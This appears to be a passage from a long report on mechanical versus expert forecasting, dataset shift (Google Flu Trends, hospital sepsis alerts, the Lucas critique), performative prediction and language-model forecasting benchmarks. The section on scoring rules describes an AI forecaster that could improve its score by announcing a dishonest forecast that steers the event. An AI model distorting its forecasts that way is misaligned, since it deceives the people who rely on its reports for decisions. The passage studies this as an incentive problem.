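| First | (750 − 650) / 75 = 1.33 | (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.25 = −0.80 | 0.53 |
| Second | (680 − 650) / 75 = 0.40 | (3.7 − 3.5) / 0.25 = 0.80 | 1.20 |

The second applicant ranks higher. If test scores counted double, the first would win by 1.87 to 1.60, so the weights can decide a close case. They matter much less across a long list of applicants. For two unrelated measures X and Y, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though each total doubles a different measure.

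### The later reviews

By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had collected 136 comparisons of mechanical prediction with clinicians' judgment. In Recht's summary, mechanical prediction was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. When the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice in practice because it costs less than an expert.

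In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research. In their strictest sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate overall. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favoured statistics, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured clinicians. The two reviews presumably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

Hiring decisions are closer to a grantmaker's. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. Formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and many had information that the formula left out. The formulas' advantage was smaller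 for promotion (0.42 against 0.36) and almost absent for academic achievement other than grades (0.47 against 0.46). Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the advantage disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome, but the experts never predicted better than the formulas.

Experts predict poorly on some of these tasks, so a formula can beat them and still predict poorly itself. The formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts for about 8%. These shares are the squares of the correlations between predictions and outcomes.

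Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored experts on political and economic events, which are closer to the questions in AI strategy. Harford sums up the result as specialists doing barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock also scored simple extrapolation rules, such as predicting that a country's recent trend would continue, and found no area in which the experts clearly beat them. In one way this is more striking than Meehl's result, because the experts had far more information than the rules used. It is less encouraging about prediction itself, since a tie may only mean that neither method predicts well far ahead. Tetlock also later identified better human forecasters, the superforecasters.

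### Why the formula wins

Experts often weigh the same kind of evidence differently from case to case. An assessor might give past achievements a lot of weight for one job candidate and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which such adjustments added little or nothing to accuracy, though they would help if the assessor had good reasons for them. A formula fitted to the assessor's judgments applies the assessor's usual weights to every candidate. That is probably why Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they were fitted to.

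Recht's argument shows how inconsistency worsens a Brier score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. If q is the share who reoffend and p is the forecast for each man, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last term is zero only if p equals q, so the best single forecast is 30%, with a score of 0.21. Suppose a judge forecasts 10% for half the men and 50% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to who reoffends. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the true rate, which adds 0.04 and brings the expected score to 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every man.

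Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" when the score is an average. This seems slightly too strong. The derivation finds the best forecasts in hindsight, whereas a real formula must rely on past rates, which may be out of date or come from a small sample. The derivation also assumes that the judge has no useful information beyond the record.

People also struggle to combine different kinds of evidence. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

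Experts can give vivid details too much weight. Dawes cites research in which single memorable cases influenced people more than statistics covering many cases. A striking anecdote in an interview can change an assessor's view of a candidate, but it doesn't affect a formula unless someone includes it as an input.

None of these advantages requires a linear formula. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the formula's advantage over experts to consistent reuse of one procedure. Simple formulas have a further advantage when conditions vary between places or periods. In the paper's simplest case, a flexible model learns a complicated pattern in one setting, and using that pattern in a new setting reduces error only if more than half of its strength carries over.

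### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula could miss a decisive fact. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given Friday. A colleague who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the 90%. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the table, but anyone can see that one would probably keep the professor at home.

Meehl replied that we can still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted an exception. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 20 involve a real broken leg that makes the formula wrong. In the other 980, it is right 80% of the time, or 784 times. An expert who changes only the 20 real exceptions raises the total to 804. If the expert also overrides the formula in 100 ordinary cases that merely look unusual, 80 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become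 right. The total falls to 744, so the expert does worse than the formula despite spotting every broken leg. For yes-or-no predictions, overriding the formula helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

People tend to override mechanical predictions too often because almost every case looks unusual to someone who knows it well. A broken leg has an obvious and nearly certain effect, while a charismatic founder or a hostile speech might matter a little or not at all. Experts also remember the exceptions they got right. Sometimes their decision helps make them right, as when an admissions officer admits a student who then does well because of the teaching.

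A formula's mistakes are easy to see. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no judge who had ever done better. The hospital noticed the errors that a person would have avoided, but it probably didn't notice that people would have made more errors overall.

An official who has seen a draft agreement between the US and China has a good reason to depart from a 1% forecast for an AI treaty. The draft is specific evidence that changes the probability a great deal, and a forecaster that relies on public sources could not have found it. A general feeling that leaders have started to take AI seriously is a much weaker reason, because the forecaster's sources probably already cover that.

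### What the successes have in common

Parole boards and employers see many similar cases. They can tell fairly clearly whether a prediction came true, usually within a few years. The relevant factors are known in advance, and their relationship with the outcome changes slowly. Kuncel and colleagues note, for example, that early and recent studies of what managers' jobs involve found much the same dimensions.

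The treaty question has few of these features. There is no long list of similar cases, so a forecaster has to choose between treaties on weapons, treaties between these two countries, and agreements to restrict a profitable technology, each of which would give a different base rate. Careful wording can make the outcome clear, but the answer may not arrive for decades, so nobody can use it to correct the forecaster's method in the meantime. Patterns from past negotiations also may not hold if AI changes what each government stands to gain, and this needs a separate check.

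Dawes thought a formula could be used even when feedback is slow. A university that cares most about what its students will achieve in 20 years cannot use those outcomes to fit weights, but it can pick factors that probably help, such as ability and past accomplishments, and weight them equally. Dawes also saw no reason to think that formulas lose accuracy faster than experts as predictions reach further ahead. This is a reasonable argument for still preferring the formula, though both methods could be nearly useless for such a distant outcome.

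The equal-weight approach requires someone to know the direction in which each factor works, because giving a factor the wrong sign makes the formula less accurate than omitting the factor would. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a formula holds up well when the true weights change, unless one switches from positive to negative, which they say no published study has observed. In AI strategy, people often disagree about the direction. A large American lead might make China keener on a treaty, or it might make the US unwilling to sign one. A serious accident could lead the two governments to cooperate or convince each to move faster.

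Mechanical prediction suits other decisions about AI much better. A funder that receives hundreds of small grant applications a year, each with a milestone due within 18 months, is in much the same position as an employer. Mechanical prediction can also suit parts of a large decision. There may be little basis for a formula that predicts a licensing law's effect on catastrophic risk, but there is more basis for one that predicts whether the bill will get out of committee, because legislatures have voted on thousands of bills.

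A formula also helped with a policy dispute that had no record of outcomes to learn from. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what they cared about, and the answers were stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, and the researchers weighted the ratings equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. The equal weights probably mattered little, because, as Dawes points out, only eight bullets remained after setting aside every bullet that another matched or beat on both stopping power and harm. The main benefit came from letting experts judge the bullets and policymakers judge the aims. People arguing about a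 licensing law could divide the work the same way.

### Whether a language model counts as mechanical

Recht treats "mechanical rule" as a synonym for "algorithm", and by that definition a language model qualifies. But the old formulas were accurate because they gave the same evidence the same weight in every case. A language model weighs the evidence anew in each case, so it might treat a founder's track record as decisive in one grant application and give it little weight in the next.

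Alur and colleagues class their own system as "judgmental" forecasting, the category that also covers human experts. They give the example of a company that predicts a property's value from the sale of similar ones, until a news article reports that a nearby building has started to tilt. This is hard to put into a statistical model, but a person or a language model can easily see that it will lower the price. Language models therefore have an advantage over the older formulas, because they can notice relevant facts that nobody thought to include. Presumably, they can also mistake irrelevant facts for reasons to change a forecast.

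There is some evidence that extra information can also fail to improve language models' forecasts about AI, much as extra knowledge about candidates failed to help the hiring experts. In one test in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models forecast the progress of AI training runs from the curve of results so far, either alone or with fuller context. The extra context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27% and made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

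Language models also vary between runs, but how much depends on the set-up. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model made the same forecast three times, from identical text, for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation was between responses and 4% between repeated answers. In the Bridgewater system, every run does its own research, which adds to the variation. A user who wants consistency closer to that of a formula can collect the evidence once and give every run the same file, though every run would then miss any evidence left out of the file.

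A model can give steady answers to a repeated question and still weigh evidence inconsistently across different questions. Goldberg's psychologists were inconsistent in both ways, and a fitted formula removed both inconsistencies. Taking the average or median of repeated answers addresses only the variation between answers to the same question. For example, the system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to start from how often deals of this kind go through, samples five forecasts and takes the median. This protects against one odd answer, but not against an overreaction to the same headline in all five forecasts.

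The old formulas were also fixed, so Burgess's points would give a prisoner the same total today as in 1928. But a company that sells forecasts may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the new version might weigh evidence differently even if it scores better on average. The old version's record is then only indirect evidence of how well the new one forecasts.

A system that uses a language model can still combine evidence mechanically, which is the step where experts did worst. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model finds and rates the evidence, and a fixed rule combines the ratings. The language model first works out a base probability, using a standard quantitative model if possible. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each a multiplier, above 1 if the factor makes the event more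 likely and below 1 if it makes the event less likely. The rule multiplies the base odds by all the multipliers. For example, a base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and multipliers of 2 and 0.8 raise the odds to 0.4, a probability of about 29%.

Cao and colleagues compared this with the same models searching the web and weighing the evidence in prose, using questions that resolved in April and May 2026.

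| Model | Question source | Brier score, weighing in prose | Brier score, fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.122 | 0.121 |

The improvement fits Dawes's account of what people do well and badly, but the fixed rule may not explain all of it. The system also makes the model search for the inputs to a specific calculation, which could help on its own. Many of the questions were about share prices, cryptocurrencies and sport, and there is a standard model to start from for a share price but not for a treaty. The multipliers are also still the model's judgments, and multiplying them assumes that the factors are separate. Suppose the model doubles the odds for a recent summit and doubles them again for a friendlier diplomatic tone, but the two are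 really the same piece of news. The forecast then rises from 20% to 50%, when it should have risen to 33%. The system tells the model to merge factors that overlap, but deciding which ones overlap is also a judgment.

The win rates from the old studies do not apply to language-model forecasters. Grove's 46% is for fixed rules applied to repeated cases, mostly using the same evidence the experts had. A funder can't use it to decide whether to believe an AI system's 1% forecast for the treaty or a diplomat's 10%. The studies do give the funder a reason to doubt the diplomat's confidence, but the system has no record on such treaties either.

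The advice about method carries over better. A funder can have a language model rate every application on the same short list of factors, then add up the ratings with equal weights and record each time someone overrules the total. The funder could also repeat Goldberg's experiment on the language model, fitting a simple formula to its forecasts for a few hundred past grants. If the formula predicts the grants' results better than the forecasts do, the language model's case-by-case adjustments are making it less accurate.

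## When past patterns stop holding

Parole boards and employers could rely on formulas partly because the patterns those formulas used changed slowly. In a regime change, the process that produces outcomes changes, and patterns learned from past data no longer hold. A forecaster with an excellent record can then become unreliable within weeks, but its record will still look excellent until enough new outcomes come in.

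### Three ways a pattern can break

Suppose a funder uses a formula to predict which research projects will succeed, based on how many papers each applicant has published. The inputs might shift. If most applicants used to be academics and most are now engineers from start-ups, the funder is applying the formula to people unlike those in its data, even if publications matter as much as before. The relation between inputs and outcome might also shift. Once a language model can draft a paper in an afternoon, a long list of publications is weaker evidence of ability. Acting on the prediction might also change the outcome. Applicants with low scores get no money, so their projects fail and the formula appears accurate.

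A shift in inputs does little harm if the forecaster has learned how they determine the outcome. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an electricity market, where the price depends on demand minus the supply from renewables. Suppose afternoon demand was 50 gigawatts and renewables supplied 10, which left 40 for other power stations and made afternoons expensive. Solar power then grows until renewables supply 30. That leaves 20, the same as on a quiet night in the past, so afternoons become cheap. A model that had learned to subtract renewables from demand still works, but one that had learned "afternoons are expensive" now predicts the wrong price.

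The two models would have looked equally good on the old data because they disagree only in conditions the past did not contain. A backtest, which is a test on questions whose answers are already known, therefore can't distinguish them. The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI policy. A forecaster that has correctly predicted that AI bills would fail might be relying on how rarely legislatures pass anything, or on how little voters have cared about AI. Its record fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts if voters start to care.

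### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched a tool that estimated US flu levels from people's Google searches. The official figures, which measure the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, come out a week or two late, so a good estimate would have given early warning. Google's engineers built the tool by combining about 45 searches in a formula, chosen from 50 million common ones because they rose and fell with the official figures. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), the tool's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with official data from 2007 and 2008 that the engineers had not used to build it.

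Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the correlation between Google Flu Trends estimates and official surveillance data fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 in the first wave, from late March to early August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that Google's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August, even though New York City was having its worst flu epidemic of the decade.

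The formula was fitted to how people search during ordinary winter flu. Searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of its search volume, and people made fewer of them during the pandemic than the amount of illness would have suggested. The virus also spread in spring and summer, whereas every outbreak in the formula's data had been seasonal. Google released a corrected version on September 24, about five months after the outbreak began, in an annual update it had already planned.

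Anyone who looked only at the overall record could have missed the failure. The correlation from March to December 2009 was 0.912, slightly higher than before the pandemic, because the much larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are perfectly correlated with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

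The corrected version, which used about 160 searches, later failed in the opposite direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. It also placed the peak of the 2012–13 winter flu season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. News coverage may have prompted healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches, including flu treatments, which may have raised the counts. The overestimates became widely known only in February 2013, about 18 months after they began, even though official figures were available for comparison every week. Google updated the tool twice more and closed it in 2015.

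Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's tool with a rule that repeats the latest official figure. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and the tool by 0.38. This comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses figures that officials revised after first publishing them. For weeks in which the first published figures are available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. An equally simple rule that repeated the figure from a year earlier was wrong by 0.73 points, so the first rule's advantage came from recent data, not simplicity alone.

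### A hospital alarm during COVID

Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID patient.

| Weeks since first COVID patient | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
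| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Some of this was a shift in inputs, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and so lost many of their healthier patients. But if that had been the only change, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%, rather than 21%. The remaining patients, many of them with COVID, also triggered alerts more often.

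The link between symptoms and sepsis probably changed as well. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever could now easily mean COVID instead. They call the extra alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so we can't tell from the counts how many were false.

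Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the system between three and four weeks after its first COVID patient. This was much faster than either of Google's corrections, probably because each alert interrupted someone who could check the patient.

A less visible failure lasted longer. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The results came out in 2021, more than a year after the hospital paused the alerts for a different reason. Missed cases produce few complaints because they don't interrupt anyone.

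Slow changes are also hard to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a different sepsis model, built on data from intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. By 2017–2019, for every 100 patients, 11 with sepsis and 89 without, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms. A nurse would be unlikely to notice a decline of that size over several years.

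### When policymakers rely on a pattern

The Phillips curve is the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. In a reply quoted in *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015), the economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent recall that the leading models of 1970 predicted unemployment below 4% if inflation stayed at 4%. This prediction was central to the model builders' advice that governments deliberately stimulate the economy.

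Suppose that in a simplified economy, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, because prices rise while agreed wages stay the same, which makes hiring more profitable. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 4%. An economist who fits a curve to such years will conclude that 4% inflation leads to 4% unemployment. But if a government keeps inflation at 4% every year, workers come to expect it and negotiate higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5%.

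According to Lucas and Sargent's *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1979), Keynesian models implied that the policies of the 1970s would produce the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s, but the result was the highest since the 1930s. In what is now known as the Lucas critique, Lucas had argued more generally in 1976 that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a pattern fitted under one policy may not hold under another.

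The failure became visible when high inflation and high unemployment occurred together, but economists were still arguing about the cause at the end of the 1970s because each bad year had other possible explanations, such as the 1973 jump in oil prices. Longer records support the critique. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied about a century of US data and 130 years of UK data. They found that the equations for wages shifted substantially when the gold standard ended in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system broke down in the late 1960s.

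But a change of policy doesn't always break a pattern quickly. The US Federal Reserve changed its approach to inflation in October 1979. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard (1984) found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders can presumably adjust to a new policy faster than employers and workers can renegotiate wages.

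The critique applies to AI regulation. Suppose AI companies report most of their incidents while reporting is voluntary and carries no penalty. A forecaster that learned from those reports could badly misjudge the effect of a law that lets regulators fine companies for each incident, because the law would change the companies' reasons for reporting.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change an outcome without any general change in policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling, like the bank's, or self-defeating, like a warning that people heed.

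Now consider a forecast that a rival AI company will reach some capability within a year, such as automating most of its own research. Suppose the rival's chance is 20% if nobody expects it to succeed. Each point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance, because other companies speed up in response and the rival then speeds up too. If f(p) is the true probability after a forecast of p, then

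f(p) = 20% + 0.5p.

A forecast of 20% raises the true chance to 30%. An updated forecast of 30% raises it to 35%, and further updates approach 40%, where the forecast matches the true chance. People watching these updates might think they were learning about the rival's progress, even though half of the final 40% came from reactions to the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction stable if it is the best one for the conditions that it creates, so that updating it would change nothing. They proved that repeated updating settles on a unique stable point if

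ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the forecasting model, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β limits how fast that penalty's slope can change. For a single probability with a squared-error penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. This means a one-point change in the forecast must move the true probability by less than one point. In the example it moves by half a point, so the updates settle.

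If the true chance responds more strongly to the forecast, successive forecasts may not settle. Suppose the true chance is 10% + 1.2p, where p is the forecast. Starting from 10%, successive forecasts are 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%. Forecasts can also swing back and forth for ever. In one of the paper's examples, the event happens only if the forecast is below 50%. After a forecast of 0%, the event happens, so the next forecast is 100%. The event then doesn't happen, and the forecast returns to 0%. A forecast that thieves will steal a company's model weights could behave a little like this if high forecasts led the company to tighten security and low ones led it to relax.

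A stable forecast is accurate but can still do harm. In the first example, the 40% forecast is correct once everyone has reacted to it, and a company that sped up because of it could later cite its accuracy as proof that speeding up was wise. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem in medicine. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly, which would make the prediction look sound.

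### What the score rewards

The Brier score normally rewards a forecaster for stating its real belief, but this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the forecast can affect the event.

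In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest because each matches the true probability. Forecasters who say 10% and 90% expect the same Brier score, 0.09, although the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

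The system can score even better with a dishonest forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, the formula gives a true probability of 94.6% and an expected score of 0.054. This forecast overstates the risk, but it scores better because announcing it makes the outcome more predictable. In the rival example, where the true chance is 20% + 0.5p, understating the risk improves the score. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24, while announcing 0% keeps the true chance at 20% and improves the expected score to 0.20.

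Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. For yes-or-no questions, special rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules are impractical because they make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In simulations with five outcomes, errors above 5–10% were common.

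These results concern incentives in simple models and don't show that any current system distorts its forecasts. If developers train a system by scoring it on past events, its forecasts can't affect the answers, so it should gain nothing from steering them. Training on live, published forecasts would be riskier because those forecasts can affect the outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) similarly distinguish learning about the world from steering it.

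A system trained only on past events may still fail to account for how its own forecasts affect events. A company worried about a rival can ask for separate forecasts of what the rival will do if the company speeds up, keeps its current pace, or proposes a joint limit. These forecasts have the usual difficulties of causal forecasting, but they make the company's own reaction part of the question. Keeping the first forecast private would prevent the rival from reacting to the forecast itself, although the rival could still react to what the company does.

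### Who recovers faster

A defender of automated forecasting can reply that experts also fail to notice when past patterns stop holding. Google's engineers knew that their tool would detect a new flu virus only if people kept searching in similar ways, but they had no outbreak to test this on. Their repairs didn't clearly help. The tool's average error after the 2009 update was 0.38 points, the same as over the whole period. Many economists also recommended policies based on the Phillips curve before the pattern it described broke down.

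How quickly a forecaster recovers after a pattern breaks depends on how it uses old data. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, compares a model fitted to a long history with a rule that repeats the latest value. Suppose the share of doctor visits for flu jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. The fitted model keeps forecasting about 2%, missing by about three points each week until someone updates it. The rule misses by three points once, then forecasts 5%.

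The rule copies the random noise in the latest figure into its forecast, and it falls behind whenever growth is exponential. If cases double every week from 100 to 200 to 400, it always forecasts half the true number. Castle therefore objects to the claim that simple methods are better in general. A complicated model can also recover quickly if its designers let it adapt.

*SynForecast* (2026) supports Castle's view with a controlled test. It compared pairs of artificial monthly series that were identical until one jumped to a new level. A rule that repeated the value from the same month of the previous year was unaffected unless the jump came within the last year. A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was strongly affected by jumps within that window and hardly at all by earlier ones. When the jump came six months before the forecast, a statistical model fitted to the whole history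 coped far better than either. Long histories therefore need not be a handicap if the method can give recent data enough weight.

Language-model forecasters can read that a pandemic has begun or a government has fallen before the change appears in any statistics. In this respect they are more like the Michigan nurses than Google's formula. But they usually start from base rates from before the change, and unlike the nurses, who could see the patients, they can find only what someone has written down.

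There is also some evidence that more capable models are not always safer to rely on when past patterns stop holding. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined forecasts of six quantities in simulated worlds. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts of the four quantities that could go into sustained decline, such as the size of a treasury. They did not do so for the other two, one of which was a count of technologies that could never fall. Perhaps the more capable models followed the existing trend more closely until it ended. The evidence is weak, since only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own, but a user can't assume that a newer model will forecast better when a trend breaks.

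It is still unclear whether a human expert or a language-model forecaster would regain accuracy faster after AI policy departs from past patterns. An expert who talks to legislators may hear of a change first, but may also see exceptions to those patterns where there are none.

### Adding the chance of a new regime

A user can include the possibility of a break in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a country will require licences for large AI training runs within two years, based on how similar bills have done. The user thinks there is a 70% chance that politics will continue roughly as before. There is a 30% chance of a new regime, perhaps after a serious AI accident, in which the law would have a 40% chance. The total is

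0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 3.5% + 12% = 15.5%.

This is three times the original forecast, and 77% of it (12 of the 15.5 points) comes from the new regime, which no track record has tested. Even a perfect record on ordinary bills supports only the 5%. If that figure were really 3% or 7%, the total would be 14.1% or 16.9%. The assumptions about the new regime matter much more:

| Chance of a new regime | Chance of the law in that regime | Total |
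| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 22.5% |

Defining the new regime by an event that an outsider could check, such as an AI accident that kills at least 100 people, makes it harder to invent a regime just to get a preferred number. The user can then ask the forecaster for the probability of that event. The 40% can come partly from data on other industries, such as how often governments passed new safety laws within two years of a major air crash or chemical leak. The user should also consider changes that would make the law less likely, such as a recession that turns voters against new regulation.

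The forecaster's 5% may already include the chance of an accident, in which case adding it again would count it twice. But the new regime alone contributes 12 points, so an overall forecast of 5% is inconsistent with the user's assumptions. Either the forecaster gives a new regime a lower probability than the user does, or it gives the law a lower chance under one. Asking for each figure separately will show where the estimates differ.

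### Warning signs

Any of the following is a reason to repeat this calculation with a higher chance of a new regime.

- The forecaster keeps missing in the same direction. If its estimates of a quantity are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, eight misses in a row on the same side have a chance of less than 1%. Google's weekly errors were not unrelated, but 100 overestimates in 108 weeks should still have prompted an investigation.
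- Recent accuracy is much worse than the long-run average. Compare the last few months separately, since the overall figure for 2009 hid a failure that had lasted all summer.
- A crude rule starts to win. A user can record what "same as last time" would have predicted and compare the errors every month. Hospitals did something similar when they replaced the sepsis model. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the old version kept running silently in the background.
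- The forecasts themselves change abruptly, as when the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks. This check works before any outcomes are known.
- Someone has changed how the data are collected or what the terms mean. Finlayson and colleagues list new diagnostic codes and new payment rules as examples in hospitals. For AI, it could be a law that makes companies report incidents they used to keep private.
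- The precedents in the written rationale all come from before an important change. Ten failed bills are weaker evidence if all ten failed before most voters had used AI.
- The people who can affect the outcome have seen the forecast, and some of them have already changed their plans because of it.
- People close to the events report that something looks wrong. The nurses' complaints stopped the sepsis alerts, but only because the hospital had someone to receive such complaints and the authority to switch the system off.

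## How accurate language-model forecasters are now

Most of the evidence that language-model forecasters have caught up with top human forecasters comes from two public comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval. Neither is precise enough to rule out a modest lead for humans or models. People still disagree about whether the comparisons are fair, how much of the systems' accuracy comes from market prices, and how much further the systems can improve.

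### ForecastBench

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives forecasters 500 yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer yet. Software writes half of them, the "dataset questions", from templates and public data. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before late December. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example from Bastani and colleagues asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September. The two halves count equally toward a forecaster's overall score.

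Most entrants have answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event 80%, a forecaster gives it 90%, and it happens. The market scores 0.04 and the forecaster scores 0.01, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.03. On dataset questions, the Institute estimates difficulty from other entrants' scores.

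It then converts each Brier score, B, to an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which higher is better. Perfect foresight gets 100, and answering 50% to every question gets 50. In autumn 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning got a little over 61. The 0.1-point gap between the top two equals about 0.0006 in Brier score, which is too small to matter in any decision.

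Harford also explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on one list, all of which happened, and a 31.1% chance to each event on another, none of which did. That score is closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

Language models probably caught up with superforecasters within two years. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters beat the best language model (p = 0.01). By October 2025, the best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

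The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for information and combines several forecasts, as the Bridgewater system does, but its forecasts come from several different models. When the Institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high don't establish a difference in accuracy between the systems and the superforecasters, but they don't show that the two are equally accurate either.

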